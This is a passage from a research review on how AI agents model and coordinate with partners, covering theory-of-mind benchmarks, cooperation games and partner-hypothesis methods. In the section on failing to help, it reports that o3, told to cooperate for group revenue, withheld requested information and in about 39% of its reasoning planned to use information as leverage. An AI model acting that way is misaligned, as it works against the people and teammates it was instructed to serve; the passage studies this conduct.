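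It is less clear how accurate the assumptions must be. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that very mild errors in the assumed behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also constructed small biases that have this effect. But they proved that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. These results are compatible because the large errors occur in worst cases that the added assumptions rule out. The table for the corridor resembles the proportional case, since the helper's loss grows steadily as $q$ falls.

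A correct model of the partner's bias may still not be enough. People tend to discount the near future steeply and the distant future much less. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that the behaviour of such agents generally reveals too little about their preferences for an observer to work out what would be best for them.

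### Wrong partner types that still work

Some wrong models do no harm. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, study agents that start from a list of partner types and update the probability of each, as agents in ad hoc teamwork do. They ask what happens if none of the listed types is right.

In their example, a partner alternates between left and right, starting with left, and the agent must choose the same side as the partner once. The agent considers two types of partner, one that always goes right and one that repeats the sequence left, right, right. Each is wrong about half the time in the long run. But both correctly predict that the partner will go right in the second round, so the agent succeeds by then, whichever type it believes in.

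Now suppose the agent's only type also alternates, but starts with right. The agent then chooses the wrong side in every round and always expects to succeed in the next. Albrecht and colleagues call a list of types critical if it can trap the agent like this, so that it expects its actions to complete the task when only different actions would. The second list is worse than having no model, because an agent that chose at random would soon succeed.

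An agent with wrong types provably has the same chance of completing its task as one that knows the true types, provided that its list of types is not critical and it only ever chooses actions that the fully informed agent might also have chosen. (This holds if the agent doesn't mind how long the task takes.) It is also guaranteed to finish as quickly if the two agents' games move between equivalent situations with the same probabilities, a stronger condition that a designer can check with standard software if the partner's possible behaviours are known. Under all of these conditions, the agent's predictions of its partner can be wrong about anything that doesn't affect what the agent should do.

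During play, however, the agent doesn't know the true type and can't check these conditions. Its probabilities only compare the types on its list with each other, so even 100% confidence in one type means only that the others fit worse. Albrecht and colleagues therefore add a statistical test. The agent uses its favoured type to generate many possible action sequences for such a partner, then checks whether the real partner's actions would be unusual among them. If so, it can try other types or switch to a safe plan. They also suggest including a type that learns from the partner's behaviour. In the trap above, that type would eventually learn that the partner starts with left.

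### Reasoning at the wrong depth

An agent can also be wrong about how deeply its partner reasons. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used the language model Llama 3.3 70B to build agents that each reason at one of three fixed levels. A level-0 agent treats its partner as part of the surroundings, while level-1 and level-2 agents assume their partner reasons one level below them.

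In the simplest test, two agents choose A or B for 15 rounds and score 5 points each time they choose differently. They start with the same choice and see only the other's last choice. The table gives their average scores. It also gives the average number of steps pairs needed to deliver a soup in Overcooked, where each attempt ended after 100 steps.

| Levels of the two agents | Points, out of 75 | Steps in Overcooked |
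|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 96 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 84 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 95–99 |
| 0 and 1 | 75 | 44 |
| 1 and 2 | 75 | 49–51 |

(Where there are two figures, they depend on which agent played which cook.)

After two agents clash by both choosing A, a level-0 agent switches to B. A level-1 agent expects its partner to switch, so it stays with A. A level-2 agent expects its partner to stay, so it switches. If both agents switch or both stay, they clash again in the next round. Thinking further ahead doesn't solve this, since a level-2 agent makes the same choice as a level-0 agent.

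Unlike the level-2 agents of Devaine and colleagues, these agents never estimate their partner's level. Mu and colleagues therefore built an adaptive agent that tracks how well each level would have predicted its partner so far. One version always relies on the level with the fewest errors, and it scored at least 70 points with every fixed partner. Two copies of this version scored zero together because they both changed their estimates of each other's level at the same time. A second version picks a level at random, favoring levels that have predicted better, and two copies of it scored about 68 points.

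The adaptive agent doesn't have to identify its partner's true level, because levels 0 and 2 make the same choices in this game and mistaking one for the other does no harm. Level also mattered less when Mu and colleagues added a third option and made the models' choices more random. Whatever one agent chose, the other then had two good replies. One mismatched pair, levels 2 and 0, scored 66 points, while levels 1 and 2 scored at most 61.

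## Do language model agents use what they know about a partner?

When asked what a partner will do next, language models often answer correctly but then choose an action that ignores the answer. This problem is different from acting on a wrong belief about a partner, which can do harm.

### Predicting a partner and adapting to it

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the two abilities separate names. Literal theory of mind is the ability to predict what another agent will do, or to answer questions about what it believes or wants. Functional theory of mind is the ability to act well with that particular agent. They measure the second by regret:

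$$\Delta=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(r_t^{*}-r_t\big),$$

where $r_t$ is the agent's reward in round $t$ and $r_t^{*}$ is what the best policy for this partner would have earned. An agent can have low regret without an explicit partner model, and Riemer and colleagues say so. Regret measures only how well its behaviour suits the partner.

Their simplest test is 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always plays the same move. A win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, so a player that picks moves at random averages 1 point less per round than one that always plays the winning move. The table compares three language models with a small learning program that just counts what has happened. The middle column shows the regret each player would have had if it had always made the best reply to its own prediction.

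| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round if it had used them | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting program | 97% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Llama 2 70B | 97% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 97% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B distilled version | 64% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

Llama 2 predicted the opponent's moves with 97% accuracy but still played about as badly as a random player. The accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the model only had to continue a run of identical words, which language models are trained to do. Even so, its own moves didn't reflect those correct predictions.

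The newer Llama 3 70B still lost 0.24 points per round when Riemer and colleagues told it the payoffs and its opponent's next move. In repeated versions of battle of the sexes and the prisoner's dilemma, its regret with the same help was six to ten times that of the counting program, which had to learn everything from scratch.

DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason before answering, played better than its own predictions would have allowed. Its answers to questions about the opponent therefore understated what it could use, whereas Llama 2's overstated it. DeepSeek-R1 was less consistent against opponents that responded to its moves in the style of tit-for-tat, with regret below 0.05 in battle of the sexes but 0.91 in rock, paper, scissors.

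#### A current model with the same gap

All of those models are old by now. *SpatialToM* (Yin, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 with videos and pictures from a simulated apartment. Most of the test consists of questions, such as which books another person has seen, so it mostly measures literal theory of mind. Gemini got 65% right, GPT-6 Astra 62% and Claude 47%, averaged over 14 kinds of question.

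Many of the errors came from misreading the pictures. When GPT-6 Astra was given a complete written record of where everything was and what everyone did, its accuracy on a sample of 280 questions rose from 61% to 87%. Most of the remaining errors came from mishandling uncertainty. In 14 cases, the other person could not tell which of several identical objects somebody had moved, but in nine of them the model still attributed to that person a definite belief about where the moved object was.

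Yin and colleagues then built one case to test whether the model would use such inferences without being asked. Two people must fetch two objects from different cabinets, one each, at the same time and without talking. The model plans for the first person and has seen both objects put away. The second person has seen only one put away, a different one in each of two videos, and will go to that one. GPT-6 Astra located the objects and correctly predicted the second person's destination in each video when asked directly. But when asked for a plan, it chose the same cabinet for the first person both times, so in one video both people would have gone to the same place.

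This is a single constructed case, and nobody carried out the plans, but it fits other reports. According to *ToMAS* (2026), frontier models in earlier research could state a partner's beliefs and still score 0% on hard tests of acting on them.

### Observing, sharing or predicting

If models don't think about their partners spontaneously, one remedy is to make them do it. Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026), in *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, tried this in simulated homes, where a robot and a simulated human tidy up together. Each plans with its own copy of a language model. Both know the task and the layout of the house, but they have to find the objects and can't send each other messages. The simulated human can also clean things, fill them and switch them on, so many tasks need both of them.

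The researchers switched three kinds of partner information on and off:

- **Observing:** When the two are in the same room, each sees what the other is doing, such as "Picking apple_0".
- **Sharing:** When they are in the same room, they automatically pool what they know about where objects are.
- **Predicting:** Before choosing an action, each planner has to predict the other's next one.

The researchers ran each of the resulting eight conditions with four planners on 1,000 tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, first without prediction and then with it.

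| Other information | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.9 → 55.0 | 76.0 → 72.9 | 80.4 → 76.0 | 82.3 → 75.2 |
| Sharing | 54.3 → 56.2 | 76.9 → 72.1 | 79.9 → 75.8 | 82.2 → 75.6 |
| Observing | 58.8 → 56.6 | 76.2 → 72.5 | 81.2 → 79.1 | 83.6 → 78.4 |
| Both | 62.3 → 57.2 | 77.5 → 72.8 | 81.1 → 78.6 | 82.4 → 80.0 |

Prediction lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons. Observing the partner changed success rates little but reduced unnecessary object moves for every planner. For DeepSeek, these fell from 38% to 28% of actions. Sharing instead shortened episodes by about a quarter for Gemini and DeepSeek.

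Sharing without observing was the worst condition for the smallest planner. Its records showed objects in new places but not that the partner had moved them, and Szlatincsán and colleagues suspect that it couldn't work out why the objects had moved. Apparently, a planner gets little use from information about what a partner has done if it can't tell that the partner did it.

#### Why would predicting hurt?

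Even with complete information about the house, the two Llama planners wrongly predicted the type of the partner's next action more than half the time. Some of their correct predictions just named what the partner was already doing. Szlatincsán and colleagues think the planners committed too early, skipping a job because they expected the partner to do it. Wasted effort fell in 11 of the 16 comparisons, so the agents were avoiding each other's work, if anything too much.

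This looks like the harm from acting on a belief whose accuracy is below break-even, and DeepSeek's results support that interpretation. Its loss from predicting shrank from 7.1 points with no other information to 2.4 with both kinds, while its predictions of the type of action improved by more than 20 points. Sivakumaran and colleagues describe a similar habit in Overcooked, where models that reasoned in words about their partner considered its next action more often but tended to settle on one line of reasoning and ignore the alternatives.

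However, the prompt may account for part of the effect. The version that asked for a prediction was longer and also listed everything the partner could do. Replies were limited to 250 tokens, so the prediction may have left less room for reasoning about the planner's own next step. A control prompt with the same list and an equally long but irrelevant prediction would help separate these explanations. Each condition had only one run, so differences of a point or two mean little. None of the four planners was a leading model, and a stronger one might predict the partner well enough to benefit from doing so.

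Without the instruction to predict, the robot's planner mentioned its partner in its reasoning in 10% of steps with the small Llama and 39% with DeepSeek. Across the four planners, those that mentioned the partner more often also had higher success rates. With the instruction, the rate of mentions rose to between 55% and 100%, but success fell. How often a model mentions its partner is therefore a poor measure of whether it is using a partner model.

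### Keeping track of who knows what

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of knowledge about a partner. Two copies of a model each get a profession and the same list of four words, and they win if they pick the same word without communicating. A word that each player would pick because it expects the other to pick it is called a Schelling point. In one game, the players are a tailor and a surgeon, and the words are *bicycle*, *scalpel*, *fabric* and *stitches*. The best choice depends on what each player knows.

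| What the players know | Expected word | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's profession | Stitches | It suits both of them |
| The tailor knows about the surgeon, but not the reverse | Scalpel | The surgeon can think only of surgery, and the tailor can allow for that |
| Neither knows the other's profession | Bicycle | It has nothing to do with either |

Both players also know which of these situations they are in. Fourteen models each played ten games in every situation, with three different prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected match nearly every time in the first two situations. In the second, most of the others did so only 20–30% of the time, usually because the tailor chose its own word or the shared one and didn't account for the surgeon not knowing about tailors.

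When neither profession was known, most models almost always failed with the more general prompts. When the prompt told them to think about what the other player knew, most still matched only 10–30% of the time. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled without that prompt. But the right answer is less clear here, because a surgeon who has never heard of the tailor has no obvious reason to prefer *bicycle* to *fabric*. The models usually picked the word that suited their own profession. Hayler and colleagues saw the same self-centred reasoning in Cat & Dog, where models justified whichever convention they had chosen as the only natural one.

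Rocca and colleagues conclude from the models' written reasoning that the most common error in the second situation was losing track of what the other player knew. They also found many games in which both players tracked this correctly and still chose different words. So models can fail at the literal part, the functional part, or both.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead is hard to interpret because the model also wrote the ten scenarios and graded the reasoning. The word lists therefore reflect its own associations between words and professions. Most of its competitors were also much smaller.

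#### Telling the right person

Someone who knows what their colleagues know must still decide what to tell them. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents 160 scenarios about this decision. In one, a manager, a personnel officer and a finance officer plan layoffs. Some facts can be shared with everyone, some only in a private message, and some, such as the name of an employee on protected leave, must stay secret. Each agent has a list of what it may share and a guide to who is likely to know what, so it doesn't have to infer either.

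The score combines four things: sharing the right facts with the right people, asking the right people for missing ones, doing so quickly, and not leaking secrets. It is a geometric mean, so one weak area pulls the whole score down. A team with 0.9 in three areas and 0.2 in the fourth would score 0.62. GPT-5 had the highest score of the six models, also 0.62. All six were particularly poor at seeking information they lacked.

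Prompts that had the agents track one another's beliefs gave the highest scores for five of the six models. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.15 to 0.40, and its rate of serious leaks fell from 9.9% to 2.7%. These prompts beat a step-by-step privacy checklist that didn't mention other agents' minds, so extra reasoning can't fully explain the improvement.

Thinking about the partner helped here but did harm in the simulated homes. One likely reason is that the two settings involved different kinds of facts about the partner. A colleague's knowledge changes slowly and bears directly on what to tell them. A partner's next move is harder to guess, and the guess is soon out of date and matters only if the move conflicts with the agent's own.

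### Failing to help when asked

In some settings, a helper doesn't have to infer anything because the partner asks for what it needs. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes a game of this kind. Ten copies of a model hold 100 pieces of information between them. Each has two tasks at a time, and each task needs four particular pieces. A public directory lists who holds what. Agents can request pieces, send them and submit finished tasks as often as they like without penalty, and they keep any piece they send.

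The instructions tell all the agents to cooperate and maximize the group's total revenue. An agent earns money only from the tasks it submits, so sending a piece doesn't change the sender's own earnings. This makes the game easier than the social dilemmas in which language models defect, because defecting in those dilemmas benefits the defector. The ceiling is about 204 tasks in 20 rounds, the number completed by agents that always ask, answer and submit.

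To find out where models fall short, Yadav and colleagues also automated half of the exchange. In one version, a program sends every useful request, and the models only have to answer. In the other, the program answers every request truthfully, and the models only have to ask and submit. The table shows the percentage of the ceiling that each model reached.

| Model | Normal game | Requests automated | Replies automated |
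|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash answers well but doesn't ask for what it needs. With o3 it is the other way round: it reaches 95% when the program answers for everyone and 15% when it has to answer for itself. Its private reasoning suggests that this was partly deliberate. About 39% of its recorded thoughts contained plans to withhold information or use it as leverage, though nothing in the game was for sale. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, the figure was zero. (Such reasoning may justify a choice after the fact instead of causing it.)

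#### The puzzle of o3-mini

A failure to cooperate, which is how Yadav and colleagues interpret a low score with automated requests, can't fully explain o3-mini's result. In the normal game, o3-mini answered 95% of the requests it received and reached 50% of the ceiling. With automated requests, it reached only 17%. If automation had only removed the need to ask, o3-mini could have kept answering and done at least as well, so automation must have changed something else.

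One possible explanation is the number of requests. At the start, each agent lacks about seven of the eight pieces it needs, so it gets about seven requests in the first round, and presumably gets them again if it doesn't answer. In the normal game, o3-mini's agents each sent little more than two messages per round, including both requests and replies. They may have handled requests well only when there were few of them. They may also have treated a request differently when they had sent none themselves. The version with automated replies doesn't settle this, because it tests asking and submitting, and an agent can do both well but still handle many incoming requests badly.

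The 17% therefore measures how o3-mini responds to automated requests, which may differ from its willingness to help. The evidence that o3 is unwilling to help is stronger, because o3 also did badly in the normal game, where it answered only 60% of requests, and it wrote down reasons for withholding.

Two of the remedies raised output without giving the agents any new information about their partners, so a lack of such information can't have been what held them back. A bonus for each piece sent, worth a tenth of a task, nearly tripled o3's output and brought it to about half of the ceiling. Spelling out the procedure (ask for what you need, send what others ask for, submit at once) doubled GPT-5-mini's output.

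The researchers also found almost no correlation between a model's general ability and its score, but with only eight models, this is weak evidence for or against a link.

### Sharing without being asked

Those eight models date from 2025. Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, tested 13 newer ones in a game that leaves more to the agents. Five copies of a model each have to work out eight hidden mathematical functions. Each agent can choose an input and see the output only a few times per function. Its goal is a high average score for itself, where a useless guess scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The prompt mentions a shared message board, but not that there are other agents or that they may be working on the same functions.

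When agents had eight tries per function and all eight functions in common, Gemini 4 Argon gained the most from the board, with its score rising from 0.63 to 0.94. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra gained about 0.1 each, and the other models gained little or nothing. Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna never posted. Claude Fable 5.1 posted about five times per game, but its agents mostly looked at an empty board, solved the problems alone and posted a summary at the end, too late to help anyone.

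In the games that Eichhorn and colleagues describe in detail, Astra's agents pooled their results after using most of their tries. Argon's agents planned first. One asked the others to "HOLD your queries" while it ran preliminary tests, and they waited, then tried different inputs.

The agents that communicated most also adjusted to whether the others had anything useful to offer. When Sol's agents had 16 tries per function, they posted about as often whether or not they had functions in common, until they read a colleague's message. After reading one, they posted another 32 messages per game if they shared all their functions and another 8 if they shared none. They had learned something about their partners and changed what they did, which is a simple form of functional theory of mind.

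Sol and Astra gained little from pooling when each agent had only four tries, which is when pooling should help most. They tended to ask for general advice, and seldom asked for particular data or noticed that they shared functions.

We can conclude less from an agent's silence in this game than in Yadav and colleagues' game, because nobody had told these agents to cooperate. A further test replaced the board with a file, in a folder the agents hadn't been told about, in which an invented agent asked for data. Of the 150 Luna agents, 149 came across the file, and none replied. Some Fable agents gave reasons for ignoring the request, for instance that it was irrelevant to their task or might be untrustworthy. Declining to send data to an unknown agent can be good judgement.

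#### Offering and using information

Models may differ more in how often they record information a partner could use than in how often they use a partner's information. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), two agents shared a store for notes, which the instructions said was for each agent's own convenience. After an agent saw its partner's entry in a list, it read the entry in 493 of 501 runs. But Gemini 3.7 Flash never wrote down an intermediate result in 100 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 9 of 50, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 nano always did. Since the agents didn't know that anyone else existed, the ones that wrote down results were only keeping notes for themselves, and helped their partners without intending to.

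*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) reports that models shared more of their private information, and shared it earlier, after this training. However, across three kinds of task, the share of discussions in which an agent withheld something important barely changed, from 18.5% to 18.7%.

### Hypotheses that have to earn their place

Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, built an agent that checks whether its predictions come true, which none of the planners in the simulated homes did. It uses a language model to write hypotheses about each of the other players in plain words, such as "always defects", and then tests them.

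1. The model reads a record of past events and proposes a hypothesis about the other player's strategy. It also sees its best earlier hypotheses, so it can improve on them.
2. For the new hypothesis and the five best old ones, it predicts what the other player will do next.
3. When the other player has acted, each hypothesis earns $r=1$ if its prediction was right and $r=-1$ if it was wrong, and its score $V$ changes to $V+0.3\,(r-V)$.
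4. Once a hypothesis scores above 0.7, the agent bases its plans on it. Until then, it uses the latest one.

A hypothesis that starts at 0 and is always right scores 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and 0.76, so it passes after four correct predictions. One mistake disqualifies it. Even a score of 1 drops to 0.4, and the hypothesis then needs more correct predictions to pass again. This lets the agent quickly detect when a partner changes strategy. The method would presumably suit an erratic partner less well, since even a good hypothesis about such a partner would often be wrong.

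Cross and colleagues tested the agent in 30 scenarios from Melting Pot, a collection of multiplayer games. The games included cooperative cooking, a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a competitive game based on rock-paper-scissors, which they ran with two players and with eight. Nobody told the agent what strategies it would meet. It beat the other language model agents in most scenarios of every game. In three of the four games, it also did better than agents trained by reinforcement learning for more than a billion steps.

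Removing parts of the program showed that scoring and refining the hypotheses mattered in the more complex scenarios. This is good evidence that a partner model works better when its hypotheses are tested. It is weaker evidence that a language model needs a partner model at all, because the rival agents also lacked other parts of the design.

Unlike forced prediction, this design has the agent form a hypothesis about its partner's lasting strategy, not just the next move, and plan from it explicitly, so a correct belief is less likely to go unused. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a similar division of labour, in which the language model suggests interpretations of what a person is doing and a separate record stores the evidence and the remaining uncertainty. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) adds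 beliefs updated by Bayes' rule to a language model agent. This agent outperformed all the other language model agents in the comparison when playing Overcooked with partners that had strong preferences.

It is less clear whether leading models still need this kind of support. Yin and colleagues had such models keep a written memory that separated what the observer knew from what the other person probably believed. The memory raised Gemini 4 Argon's average score from 65% to 72%. Its largest gain, from 43% to 71%, was on questions about how the other person's beliefs should change. Claude Opus 5.5 improved by three points, and GPT-6 Astra got slightly worse. Some of the memories contained an early mistake about what somebody could see, which the models carried through later updates.
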